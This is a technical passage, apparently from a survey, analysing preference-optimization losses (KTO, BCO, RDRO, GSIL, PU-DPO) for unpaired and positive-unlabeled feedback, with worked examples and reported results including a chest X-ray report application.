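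Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt changes neither the optimal policy nor the Bradley-Terry preferences, but does change the values KTO assigns to responses if the reference point stays fixed. They suggest this may help explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with model judges. The result also means that KTO depends on a quantity that comparisons cannot determine.

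### KTO's reference point and class weights

KTO is based on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. With $\rho = p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}}$, its loss for a single example is

$$\text{good: } \lambda_+\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(\log\rho - z_0))\big], \qquad \text{bad: } \lambda_-\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - \log\rho))\big]$$

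Here $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ are the class weights, and the reference point $z_0$ is meant to be the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. Because sampling from the policy would be slow, KTO estimates the divergence by matching each prompt in a small batch with the response to another prompt, averaging $\log\rho$ over these mismatched pairs, and replacing a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased. All the examples in the batch share it, so it can't supply a separate offset for each prompt.

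The reference point still helps. Removing it when training a Mistral-based model on UltraFeedback lowered the model's score from 53.5 to 49.5 on GSM8K and from 52.6 to 49.0 on BIG-Bench Hard.

The class weights determine which responses KTO promotes. Let $n_+$ and $n_-$ be the numbers of good and bad examples. Because $\sigma(-u) = 1 - \sigma(u)$, the two terms for one response combine into

$$-\big(\lambda_+ n_+\, p^+ - \lambda_- n_-\, p^-\big)\;\sigma\big(\beta(\log\rho - z_0)\big)$$

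plus a constant. Training raises the response's probability if the first bracket is positive, that is, if

$$w > \frac{\lambda_-\, n_-}{\lambda_+\, n_+}$$

The reference point doesn't appear in this condition. It affects only how hard KTO pushes, and the push is strongest where $\log\rho = z_0$.

With the default equal class weights, the threshold for UF-G is $9{,}644/6{,}088 = 1.58$. KTO would then lower the probability of a response that is 1.5 times as common among good outputs as among bad ones. If Takahashi and colleagues kept the default, this may have contributed to KTO's low scores on that dataset.

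Based on experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that $\lambda_+ n_+/(\lambda_- n_-)$ is between 1 and 1.5, which puts the threshold between 0.67 and 1. To test whether KTO benefits from data that came in pairs, they randomly discarded up to 90% of the good examples before training Llama 7B. With a tenth of the good examples left, they followed their recommendation by setting $\lambda_+$ to 13.33 and $\lambda_-$ to 1, and KTO still did better than DPO. Random deletion leaves $p^+$ unchanged, so this was a class-prior shift, and reweighting is the right remedy. We can't tell from this test what happens without the correction.

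Their experiments with other weights on balanced data come closer, because halving $\lambda_+$ moves the threshold as much as losing half of the good examples would:

| Weight on good examples, $\lambda_+$ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.33 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for $w$ | 2 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 47.0 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 52.0 | 43.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 30.5 | 50.6 | 52.6 | 45.4 | 45.3 |

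A threshold of 2 lowered the percentage of correct answers on BIG-Bench Hard by 22 points. Even a weight of 1.33, which is inside the recommended range, lowered it by 7 points, so the rule is only a rough guide.

### BCO's bound and reward shift

Binary classifier optimization (BCO) uses the logistic loss, so unlike KTO it can estimate the ratio. Jung and colleagues justify it with a bound on the DPO loss. For a good response with implicit reward $r_w$ and a bad one with $r_l$,

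$$(1+e^{-r_w})(1+e^{\,r_l}) = 1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)} + e^{-r_w} + e^{\,r_l}$$

The logarithm of the left side is the classifier's loss on the two responses, and the logarithm of the first two terms on the right is the DPO loss. The other two terms are positive, so the classifier's loss is always larger than the DPO loss. Jung and colleagues conclude that minimizing the classifier's loss implicitly minimizes the DPO loss.

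The gap can be large. With rewards of 3 for the good output and 1 for the bad one, the DPO loss is 0.13 and the classifier's loss is 1.36. Subtracting a shift $\delta$ from both rewards leaves the DPO loss unchanged but can narrow the gap, which is smallest when $\delta$ is halfway between the rewards. Here $\delta = 2$ lowers the classifier's loss to 0.63. With unpaired data, BCO sets $\delta$ to the midpoint between the average rewards of the good and bad examples, smoothed over recent batches.

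Lowering an upper bound on the DPO loss may not bring the loss near its minimum, so the bound is a weak justification. Jung and colleagues argue that the gap between the bound and the loss shrinks as training raises $r_w$ and lowers $r_l$. But under likelihood displacement, $r_w$ falls along with $r_l$, and without a shift, the term $e^{-r_w}$ in the gap grows.

Ratio estimation gives a better reason for the shift. The classifier needs $r - \delta = \log w$. By construction, $r - \delta$ averages zero when good and bad examples get equal weight, so $\log w$ must average zero as well. Its average is

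$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p^+\|p^-) - \mathrm{KL}(p^-\|p^+)\big]$$

In the three-response example, both divergences are 0.896, so BCO's shift equals the offset of $-0.90$ that the classifier needs. When the divergences differ, the shift is off by half the difference. BCO also uses the same shift for all prompts, although the correct offset varies from prompt to prompt.

Jung and colleagues tested the shift by training StableLM 2 1.6B and Mistral 7B on Anthropic's dialogues and UltraFeedback. Every prompt had both a good and a bad response, so differences between prompts couldn't confound the result. The plain classifier loss did worse than DPO, but adding the shift improved it markedly, and it then beat DPO in two of the four combinations of model and dataset.

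### Reweighting prompts

Pointwise data often have different prompts for good and bad responses. Jung and colleagues give the example of a model that writes well but codes badly, so most of its thumbs-up labels come from writing prompts and most of its thumbs-down labels come from coding prompts. A classifier can then lower its loss by raising the reward of every response to a writing prompt.

The log-odds that minimize the loss contain an extra term for each prompt, $\log\frac{t(x)}{1-t(x)}$. BCO removes this term by multiplying the loss on each bad example by $p^+(x)/p^-(x)$, the density of its prompt among the good examples divided by its density among the bad ones. This is the usual remedy for covariate shift, which Tian (2024) derives in *Lecture 3* by rewriting an average over one distribution as a weighted average over another. If annotators approve 90% of the answers to writing prompts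 and 10% of those to coding prompts, and both kinds of prompt are equally common, the weights are 9 for bad writing answers and $1/9$ for bad coding answers.

To estimate the weights, BCO converts each prompt into a vector with a small embedding model and trains a logistic regression to predict whether the prompt came with a good or a bad response. Jung and colleagues use the predicted odds as the density ratio:

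$$\frac{p^+(x)}{p^-(x)} = \frac{P(\text{good}\mid x)}{P(\text{bad}\mid x)}$$

In an appendix, they note that this assumes equal numbers of good and bad examples. In general, the right side also needs a factor of $n_-/n_+$, the same kind of class-prior factor as in the reduction of Nock and colleagues. For the counts in UF-G, the missing factor is 1.58. Without it, the bad examples get 63% of their intended weight, which shifts all the log-odds by 0.46.

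Whether this happens in practice depends on whether the code balances the classifier's two classes and how it averages the loss. In one public implementation, Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer*, the classifier uses 1,024 prompts by default, but the documentation does not include whether it balances the classes. The published loss averages the good and bad examples separately. If a program averages over all examples together, the bad ones count 1.58 times as much because there are more of them, and the error cancels. Balancing the classifier would then introduce an error of the same size in the opposite direction.

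Hugging Face also limits the weights to between 0.5 and 10 by default. This keeps a few prompts from dominating, but it raises the weight for coding prompts from $1/9$ to 0.5, which is 4.5 times too high. The weight of 9 for writing prompts is within the limits and doesn't change.

Jung and colleagues tested reweighting on mixtures of ShareGPT conversations and the FLAN collection of language tasks. They varied the share of the data in which each prompt had both a good and a bad response. In the rest, the good examples came from ShareGPT and the bad ones from FLAN. Reweighting helped across a broad range of shares. On ShareGPT prompts, the gain was especially noticeable when the share was high, even though the mismatch that reweighting is meant to correct is smallest there. When the share was only a quarter, preference training with KTO, or with BCO without reweighting, made the model worse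 on FLAN prompts, while BCO with reweighting made it better.

They also trained StableLM on the labeled GPT-3.5 answers and compared its outputs with GPT-3.5's:

| | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Classifier loss alone | 12.18 |
| With reward shift | 13.75 |
| With prompt reweighting | 14.84 |
| With both | 16.16 |

The last result used an average of eight prompt classifiers. With a single one, the win rate was 14.60%. (The text of the paper gives 21.59% and 25.09% for the same comparison, without explaining the difference.)

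Two variants make it less clear that the density ratio is responsible for the gain. One replaced the ratio with the entropy of the classifier's prediction, which is highest for prompts that are equally likely to come with either label, and still beat KTO and unweighted BCO. The other applied the inverse ratio to the good examples, which is just as valid in theory. It did best on one dataset but worse than no reweighting on another. Much of the benefit may come from reducing the influence of prompts that mostly come with one label.

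### RDRO with the wrong share

In RDRO, $t$ appears in the loss itself. Setting the derivative to zero for one response gives $\rho = w/(tw + 1 - t)$, whether or not $t$ is correct. If the true share is $t^*$, the reference probability is $p^-(t^*w + 1 - t^*)$. Multiplying the two, and using $p^+ = w\,p^-$, gives the policy that the loss aims for:

$$p_{\text{ref}}\,\rho = p^+ \times \frac{t^*w + 1 - t^*}{t\,w + 1 - t}$$

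When $t = t^*$, the fraction is 1 and the target is $p^+$. When $t^* = 0.5$ and $t = 0.2$, the fraction is $3.5/2 = 1.75$ for a response with $w = 6$, 1 for B, and 0.7 for C, which has $w = 1/6$. Setting $t$ too low therefore exaggerates the difference between good and bad responses, and setting it too high reduces that difference.

These targets add up to 1.42, so no policy can match them all. The best valid policy is about (0.68, 0.25, 0.06), compared with the good distribution of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). With $t = 0.8$, the best valid policy is about (0.46, 0.34, 0.20).

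The error is limited because the fraction always lies between $t^*/t$ and $(1-t^*)/(1-t)$. For $t^* = 0.5$ and any $t$ from 0.3 to 0.7, every target is within a factor of 1.67 of its correct value. Also, $\rho$ increases with $w$ for every $t$, so the loss still ranks responses in the same order.

### An easy prompt and a hard one

A shared $t$ can be right on average and wrong for every prompt. Take an easy prompt with $t(x) = 0.9$ and a hard one with $t(x) = 0.1$, and use 0.5 for both. Let the good and bad distributions be those of the three-response example, and let each prompt have equal numbers of good and bad examples:

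| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good distribution, both prompts | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Easy prompt, reference policy | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Easy prompt, after training | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Hard prompt, reference policy | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Hard prompt, after training | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.23 |

Before normalization, the target for A is 1.57 times what it should be on the easy prompt, where the model was already good, and 0.43 times what it should be on the hard prompt, where the model had the most to learn. A would have to become four times as likely to match the good distribution on the hard prompt, but with $t = 0.5$ the target is never more than double the original probability.

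The outcome is worse if the labels come from the reference policy's ordinary outputs, because 90% of the good examples then belong to the easy prompt. RDRO's target becomes

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{good}\mid x,y)}{t}$$

so it raises a response only if annotators approve it more than half the time. On the hard prompt, they approve A 40% of the time. It is the best response available, and RDRO lowers its probability. On the easy prompt, they approve C 60% of the time, so RDRO raises the probability of the worst response. KTO with equal weights pushes in the same directions, since its condition also reduces to an approval rate above one half.

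Lowering the probability of every labeled response to a hard prompt can also shift probability to unlabeled responses. A pairwise loss avoids this because it requires only a ranking of A above B and C.

### Why the sweep over $t$ found little harm

Takahashi and colleagues trained RDRO with a range of values of $t$ and measured AlpacaEval win rates. RDRO beat DDRO at every value they tried on UF-G, and the two remained comparable on MIX-14K. They conclude that RDRO doesn't need precise tuning of $t$. They note that RDRO does well even though the true share may vary between prompts in both datasets.

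The limits on the error explain part of this robustness, but the start of training explains more. At that point $\rho = 1$, and the upward push on a good response and the downward push on a bad one both equal $(1-t)/2$. Changing $t$ from 0.2 to 0.8 therefore shrinks every gradient to a quarter of its size without changing its direction. AdamW, the optimizer they used, divides updates by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels most of this change in scale. So $t$ begins to matter only once the policy has moved away from the reference, and training for a single epoch with a small learning rate limited how far it moved.

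The sweep is good evidence that a developer can use a rough $t$ for a short run, but weak evidence about how close the model gets to the target $p^+$, because a win rate doesn't measure that distance and nobody knew the true share for these models. The sweep also can't detect the problem with easy and hard prompts, because raising a shared $t$ helps the easy prompts and hurts the hard ones, so the average can stay flat while $t$ is wrong for both. Takahashi and colleagues add that their error bound remains finite for any $t$, but the bound applies only if the mixture assumption holds with the value in use.

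Unequal sample sizes can do measurable harm when the estimated ratio itself is the outcome. Awaya, Xu and Ma (2025), in *Two-sample Comparison through Additive Tree Models for Density Ratios*, simulated pairs of distributions whose ratio they knew. They compared AdaBoost, a classifier made of many small decision trees, with a tree method of their own that gives both groups equal total weight. The table shows the mean squared error of the log-ratio on 20-dimensional data, with 5,000 samples from each distribution or with 9,000 and 1,000:

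| Difference between the distributions | AdaBoost, 50:50 | AdaBoost, 90:10 | Equal weights, 50:50 | Equal weights, 90:10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of the whole distribution | 0.061 | 0.139 | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Shift of one component | 0.070 | 0.173 | 0.057 | 0.097 |
| Change in spread | 0.137 | 0.264 | 0.128 | 0.210 |

Both methods get worse because 1,000 samples carry less information than 5,000, but AdaBoost gets worse by more. Awaya and colleagues attribute its larger decline to early stopping. AdaBoost starts by giving every sample a probability of one half, which corresponds to a ratio of $1/9$, not 1, after the standard correction for 9,000 and 1,000 samples. Stopping early leaves the estimate too close to this starting point, so it shows a difference even where there is none. The two AdaBoost losses have the same optimum once corrected, and the bias comes from stopping before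 reaching it.

The simulations used decision trees, so their numbers don't carry over to language models, but the mechanism partly does. A policy starts at $\rho = 1$, which does mean no difference from the reference, and RDRO averages good and bad examples separately, as the equal-weight method does. KTO with default weights lacks this protection. A prompt classifier like BCO's could have the same bias if its regularization also shrinks the intercept, the constant term that would otherwise account for the imbalance.

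The sweep and the simulations don't conflict. Takahashi and colleagues varied a number in the loss and measured the quality of chat responses, while Awaya and colleagues varied the data and measured the error in the ratio.

### Using a separate share for each prompt

Takahashi and colleagues suggest replacing $t$ with a prompt-dependent share $t(x)$ estimated by a small model. The replacement is exact if good and bad examples have the same distribution of prompts, as they do in their derivation. It isn't exact with ordinary feedback, because a hard prompt's low share already makes its good examples scarce, and putting $t(x)$ into the loss counts that low share twice. For response A on the hard prompt, RDRO's target would be 0.69 times the reference probability instead of the correct 4 times.

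Combining the two corrections solves this. Weighting the hard prompt's bad examples by $1/9$, as BCO does, and using $t(x) = 0.1$ in RDRO's loss gives a target of exactly 4. Nobody appears to have tested the combination on a language model. Estimating $t(x)$ well would also take several labeled responses per prompt. Even ten labels leave a standard error of up to 0.16, and the labels help only if annotators mark both good and bad responses.

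## Missing approval treated as rejection

Users of a chat application rarely mark both good and bad responses. Someone who asks for a recipe, likes the answer and starts cooking may never press the thumbs-up button. The log then looks the same as if the user had disliked the answer, so a developer who treats every missing click as a rejection labels a good answer as bad.

Statisticians call such records positive-unlabeled (PU) data, which consist of cases known to be positive and unlabeled cases that include both positives and negatives. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list diagnosed diseases. Diabetes often goes undiagnosed, so a record that doesn't mention it is weak evidence that the patient doesn't have it.

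### What missing clicks do to the ratio

The usual starting assumption is that positives are selected completely at random (SCAR). Every good response then has the same chance $c$ of getting a click, and bad responses never get one. Suppose that $c = 0.4$ and that the reference policy writes 1,000 answers with the probabilities of the three-response example, where $t = 0.5$:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
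| Answers written | 350 | 300 | 350 |
| Answers users liked | 300 | 150 | 50 |
| Answers users clicked | 120 | 60 | 20 |
| Approval rate | 0.857 | 0.5 | 0.143 |
| Click rate | 0.343 | 0.2 | 0.057 |
| Good over bad, $w$ | 6 | 1 | 0.167 |
| Clicked over all answers | 1.71 | 1 | 0.286 |
| Clicked over unclicked answers | 2.09 | 1 | 0.242 |

The click rate is 0.4 times the approval rate for every response, so a classifier trained on clicks gets the scale wrong but still ranks A above B and B above C. Dividing its output by $c$ restores the approval rate, but Bekker and Davis warn that this works only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate.

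The density ratio shrinks too. Under SCAR, the clicked answers follow the good distribution $p^+$. Dividing $p^+$ by $p_u$, the distribution of all answers in the pool, gives the relative density ratio, which can't exceed $1/t$. Comparing clicked answers with only the unclicked ones raises this limit slightly to $(1-tc)/(t(1-c))$, which is 2.67 here.

The harm depends on the training method. KTO with equal weights raises a response's probability only if more than half of its labels are positive, so it would lower the probability of all three responses, including A. DPO, trained on random pairs of clicked and unclicked answers, would come closer to the good distribution of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) than it would with complete labels, because the smaller ratios offset its tendency to overshoot. With $\beta = 1$, its policy is (0.655, 0.269, 0.076), compared with (0.854, 0.122, 0.024) for complete labels.

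### Recovering the loss on bad responses

Estimating $w$ itself with a classifier requires the average loss on bad responses. The developer has no sample of these, but can estimate their average loss using the mixture. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh et al., 2026) gives the derivation for preference optimization.

Let $z$ be the classifier's log-odds that a response is good. Predicting "good" costs $-\log\sigma(z)$, and predicting "bad" costs $-\log(1-\sigma(z))$. Write $R_p(+)$ and $R_p(-)$ for the averages of these two losses over good responses, $R_n(-)$ for the average of the "bad" loss over bad responses, and $R_u(-)$ for its average over the whole pool. With complete labels, the total loss, or risk, would be

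$$R = t\,R_p(+) + (1-t)\,R_n(-)$$

A share $t$ of the pool is good and the rest is bad, so

$$R_u(-) = t\,R_p(-) + (1-t)\,R_n(-)$$

Solving the second equation for $(1-t)\,R_n(-)$ and putting the result into the first gives

$$R = t\,R_p(+) + R_u(-) - t\,R_p(-)$$

The formula computes the loss on the whole pool as if every response were bad, then subtracts the part of that loss that fell on good responses. Every term is an average over clicked answers or over the pool, so no bad response needs a label. In the example, with the correct log-odds, the terms give 0.2475 + 0.9430 − 0.6955 = 0.4950, exactly what complete labels would give.

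For the logistic loss, the two averages over good responses combine, because $-\log\sigma(z) + \log(1-\sigma(z)) = -z$:

$$R = R_u(-) - t\,\mathbb{E}_{p^+}[z]$$

This form shows what happens if the estimate of $t$ is too low. An estimate equal to $tc$, the share of answers with a click (0.2 in the example), gives the same loss as counting every unclicked answer as bad. An estimate between $tc$ and the true $t$ corrects part of the error. An estimate below $tc$ is worse than no correction, because the loss then treats even clicked answers as partly bad.

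### When the estimated loss turns negative

A flexible network can memorize which answers got clicks. Suppose it gives log-odds of 10 to every clicked answer and −10 to the rest. In the example, $R_u(-)$ is 2.0 and $t\,R_p(-)$ is 5.0. Their difference, −3.0, is meant to estimate $(1-t)\,R_n(-)$, which can't be negative. The true risk of this classifier is +3.0, because it gives log-odds of −10 to the 300 good answers without clicks. More extreme log-odds lower the estimate without limit while the true risk keeps rising.

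Kiryo and colleagues identified this kind of overfitting in 2017, as Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, recount. Their remedy is to replace a negative estimate with zero:

$$R = t\,R_p(+) + \max\big(0,\; R_u(-) - t\,R_p(-)\big)$$

With the $\max$, memorization brings no further gain once the estimate falls below zero. The slope there is zero, so the $\max$ doesn't correct a model that has already overfitted. Only the term that raises the scores of clicked answers still affects training. The $\max$ also biases the estimate upward, because in small batches the estimate is sometimes negative by chance even for a good model, and replacing those values with zero raises the average.

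Kato and Teshima extended the correction to density-ratio estimation in 2021. If the ratio $p/q$ never exceeds a limit $M$, then $q - p/M$ is never negative, so the average of a non-negative loss over it can't be negative either. A program can therefore replace a negative estimate of that average with zero. When $q$ is the pool and $p$ is the good distribution, $M = 1/t$ and $q - p/M$ is the bad part of the pool, as in the 2017 method. Their more general version needs an assumed limit on the ratio instead of a class prior.

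### The model's own outputs as negatives

A model can write its own unlabeled responses, so nobody has to collect them. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a 2024 method, uses demonstrations as the good responses and the model's own outputs as the bad ones. *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader family of such losses, called generalized self-imitation learning (GSIL). Both methods treat the model's unlabeled outputs as negative, even though some will be as good as the demonstrations.

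In principle, treating missing approval as rejection does no harm. Suppose a share $t$ of the model's outputs follow the same distribution as the demonstrations, $p^+$. SPIN applies the DPO loss to pairs of a demonstration and a model output, so with $\beta = 1$ its target is still $p^+$. A positive-unlabeled (PU) correction would replace the ratio $p^+/p_{\text{ref}}$ with $w$ and make the policy overshoot $p^+$.

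GSIL scores each response separately. With logistic loss and $\rho = p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}}$, it minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{p^+}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\log\rho + \gamma)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\big(1-\sigma(\beta\log\rho + \gamma)\big)\big]$$

$\gamma$ is the logarithm of a class-prior weight, which is the ratio of demonstrations to model outputs, but Xiao and colleagues tune it like any other setting. Benchmark accuracy consistently improved as they raised it. They suggest that a larger $\gamma$ puts more emphasis on the demonstrations, but in the published loss it puts less. At the start of training, $\rho = 1$, so with $\gamma = 0$ the upward push on demonstrations and the downward push on model outputs both have a weight of 0.5, before multiplication by $\beta$. With $\gamma = 1$, the weight on demonstrations falls to 0.27 and the weight on model outputs rises to 0.73.

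The offset that pointwise losses need is a better explanation. The loss is lowest when $\beta\log\rho + \gamma = \log(p^+/p_{\text{ref}})$, and the policy's probabilities then add up to one only if

$$\gamma = \beta\log\sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p^+(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This is zero when $\beta = 1$ and normally positive when $\beta$ is smaller, and it never exceeds $\log(1/t)$. In the three-response example with $\beta = 0.1$, it is 0.43. Increasing $\gamma$ somewhat should therefore help, although the theory also predicts that too large a value will hurt.

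Xiao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on the chosen responses in UltraFeedback. The table shows the logistic version of GSIL. HumanEval tests programming.

| | GSM8K | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.1 | 26.8 | 6.25 |
| SPIN | 28.6 | 31.7 | 6.47 |
| GSIL, first round | 31.8 | 36.6 | 6.89 |
| GSIL, third round | 30.5 | 42.2 | 6.97 |

During training with SPIN, the implicit reward of the demonstrations fell below zero, so the model became less likely to produce them than before. With GSIL, the reward stayed positive. Xiao and colleagues think this difference explains GSIL's gains in mathematics and programming, where the demonstrations are likely to be correct answers. Their explanation is plausible because SPIN's pairwise loss allows the same likelihood displacement as DPO.

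The improved model generates the negatives in each new round, so more of them are as good as the demonstrations. The ratios then move toward 1, and the model has less to learn from. SCAR can also fail here when the demonstrations come from other models, as UltraFeedback's responses do. A classifier can recognize those models' style and count a good answer in the trained model's own style as bad.

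### Why the data do not determine $t$

A click rate of 20% is consistent with users who like 20% of answers and click on all the ones they like, and with users who like half of the answers and click on 40% of the ones they like. Even if we knew the distribution of liked answers, $p^+$, and of the whole pool, $p_u$, exactly, any share $t$ of liked answers would be possible as long as the remainder, $p_u - t\,p^+$, is nowhere negative.

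In the three-response example, $p^+ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ and the pool is $(0.35, 0.3, 0.35)$. Response A sets the limit because $0.6\,t$ can't exceed 0.35, so $t$ can be anything from 0 to 0.583. At $t = 0$ the bad distribution is the pool itself, and at $t = 0.583$ it is $(0, 0.3, 0.7)$. Every value in this range fits $p^+$ and the pool equally well, so the true value of 0.5 can't be identified from these two distributions alone.

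Choosing a value requires a further assumption. Most methods assume that some kind of case is always positive, which Bekker and Davis call local certainty. Their example is a web page with a "buy" button, which is always commercial. If some response is always good, then no bad response looks like it, and $t$ equals the largest value allowed. Otherwise, the largest allowed value is too high, because it equals $t$ divided by the highest approval rate of any response, here $0.5/0.857 = 0.583$.

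Earlier methods overestimated by more. They scaled the positive distribution by a factor $\theta$ and chose the $\theta$ that made $\theta\,p^+$ most similar to the pool. *Class-prior Estimation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, 2016) shows that this overestimates the share of positives whenever the classes overlap. Because $\theta\,p^+$ is fitted to the whole pool, including its negatives, a larger $\theta$ fits better. In the example, minimizing the Pearson divergence gives $\theta = 0.737$. Minimizing the KL divergence always gives $\theta = 1$.

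du Plessis and colleagues therefore add an infinite penalty wherever $\theta\,p^+$ exceeds the pool. With the $L_1$ distance, the divergence is then simply $1-\theta$ for every permitted $\theta$, and its minimum is at the largest one, 0.583 in the example. They present this as a correct estimate, but it is correct only under local certainty. With real samples, they estimate the penalized distance with Gaussian kernels, for which the solution has an exact formula and is very fast to compute.

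Best-bin estimation needs only a classifier that ranks well. Kobayashi and colleagues describe how it works. A classifier learns to tell labeled positives from unlabeled cases. For each threshold, the method divides the share of unlabeled cases above it by the share of positives above it:

$$\frac{q_u}{q_p} = t + (1-t)\,\frac{q_n}{q_p}$$

The last term is the contribution of negatives that score above the threshold. It is at least zero, so each quotient is an upper bound on $t$, and the method takes the smallest. In the example, a threshold that includes only A gives $0.35/0.6 = 0.583$, and one that includes A and B gives $0.65/0.9 = 0.722$. High thresholds include fewer negatives but leave fewer cases to count, so the smallest quotient may be small partly by chance.

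Bekker and Davis compared nine estimators on data that satisfied SCAR. The penalized $L_1$ method had the largest average error, 0.37, which is too large to be useful for a share between 0 and 1. Their own method had the smallest, 0.08. They also mention that a developer can label a small random sample instead. Labeling 400 examples gives $t$ a standard error of at most 0.025 and requires neither SCAR nor local certainty.

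### Omitted findings in chest X-ray reports

Kobayashi and colleagues apply the PU risk to models that write reports on chest X-rays. Such models learn from reports by radiologists, who don't mention everything an image shows. In intensive care, for example, a doctor may order an X-ray to check the position of a tube, and the radiologist may leave out a mildly enlarged heart.

To measure such omissions, two radiologists reviewed images from CheXpert, a public dataset. A finding counted as present if either radiologist judged it definitely or probably present, which is a generous standard. The original reports omitted 16 of 142 pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs), or 11%; 21 of 55 cases of atelectasis (partial lung collapse), or 38%; and 14 of 32 cases of cardiomegaly (enlarged heart), or 44%.

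The method, PU-DPO, starts from a report written by the reference model. A second language model edits it into two versions, one that mentions a particular finding and one that doesn't. If the radiologist's report mentions the finding, the version that mentions it is the known winner; otherwise, the pair is unlabeled. The training loss is the PU risk with the non-negative correction, and $z$ is DPO's margin between the two versions.

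To test this with known answers, the researchers took images whose reports stated clearly whether a finding was present, half of them positive. They then deleted the finding from a random 10%, 20% or 30% of the positive reports and trained MedGemma, a medical model with 4 billion parameters. PU-DPO received the correct $t$ of 0.5. Dr-DPO is a version of DPO designed to tolerate wrong preference labels. The table shows sensitivity, the share of true findings that the trained model reported:

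| Share of mentions deleted | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion, DPO | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Pleural effusion, Dr-DPO | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Pleural effusion, PU-DPO | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Cardiomegaly, DPO | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Cardiomegaly, Dr-DPO | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Cardiomegaly, PU-DPO | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

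PU-DPO kept its sensitivity as omissions increased. Its specificity (the share of images without the finding for which the model didn't report it) stayed at 0.95 for effusion at the highest omission rate. For cardiomegaly, it was 0.87, compared with 0.91 for DPO. Each result comes from a single training run, which may be why DPO's sensitivity for effusion recovers in the last column.

The researchers also trained PU-DPO with a wrong $t$, using the effusion data with 20% of mentions deleted:

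| | DPO | PU-DPO, $t=0.4$ | PU-DPO, $t=0.5$ (correct) | PU-DPO, $t=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Specificity | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Half of the images show an effusion, but a fifth of the reports on those images no longer mention it, so 40% of all images have a positive label. Setting $t$ to the labeled share gives back the uncorrected loss, so PU-DPO with $t = 0.4$ should match DPO, and it does. Kobayashi and colleagues write that the loss approaches standard DPO as $t$ goes to zero. By their formula, the loss matches standard DPO when $t$ equals the labeled share, and a value near zero would train the model to leave the finding out of every report.

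This also helps reconcile the paper's main text, which describes a low estimate of $t$ as safe, with its appendix, which recommends a high one. A low estimate is safe only down to the labeled share, where the correction disappears. A high estimate finds more true cases but also produces more false alarms, and whether missed cases or false alarms are worse is a medical question.

For real reports, the researchers used best-bin estimation to estimate the share of hidden positives for each of seven subtypes of the findings. The estimates look too high. For small left-sided effusions in CheXpert, the method estimated that 17% of unlabeled images were positive, though subtypes like this typically make up 1–5% of the data. Even if 5% of reports mention such an effusion, the estimate implies that reports omit about three quarters of them, compared with 11% of effusions in general. Small effusions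 are easier to overlook, but the theory also predicts overestimation when no image features make a finding certain.

A test on 500 CheXpert images, labeled by the majority vote of five radiologists, checked whether the trained models found what the original reports had missed. PU-DPO recovered more omitted cases than DPO for atelectasis, but not for cardiomegaly. This may be because the cardiomegaly data violate SCAR, since images whose reports mentioned the condition differed significantly from those whose reports omitted it ($p = 0.016$). A statistical comparison found no such difference for atelectasis or effusion, but the set had only 20 omitted effusions, so it could easily have missed a difference for effusion.

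The experiment with deleted mentions supports this explanation. PU-DPO worked for cardiomegaly when the omissions were random, with a sensitivity of 0.78 against 0.68 for DPO. The method can therefore handle this finding, and the way radiologists omit it likely caused the failure. The test set is small, and Kobayashi and colleagues don't claim that the improvements are statistically certain.

Labeled positives can also be wrong. A radiologist checked 20 training pairs in which the original report mentioned the finding and judged only 14 of the preferred versions clinically correct. Most of the problems came from the original reports, which stated findings with more certainty than the image supported. The PU risk does not correct for such errors.

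### Why methods for flipped labels miss omissions

Dr-DPO did no better than plain DPO at the highest omission rate, and for effusion it did worse. Like most methods for noisy preferences, it is a poor match for errors that all go in one direction. The three-response example shows the difference between symmetric flips, which turn good labels into bad ones and bad into good at the same rate, and omissions, which only remove good labels:

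| Share labeled good | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.857 | 0.5 | 0.143 |
| 30% of labels flipped | 0.643 | 0.5 | 0.357 |
| 60% of good labels missing | 0.343 | 0.2 | 0.057 |

When missing approval is recorded as rejection, every output's share of good labels moves toward zero, and even A, which users like 86% of the time, ends up with mostly bad labels. Label flips at a rate below one half move each share toward 0.5 but never across it, so the majority label stays correct.

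Dr-DPO reduces the influence of pairs with a large loss, on the theory that these are mislabeled. When the labeling errors are omissions, this can instead reduce the influence of correct labels. For example, a model trained on incomplete reports might learn to give a finding a probability of only 30%. Its loss is then 0.36 on a hidden positive, where the label wrongly favors leaving the finding out, and 1.20 on a correctly labeled positive.

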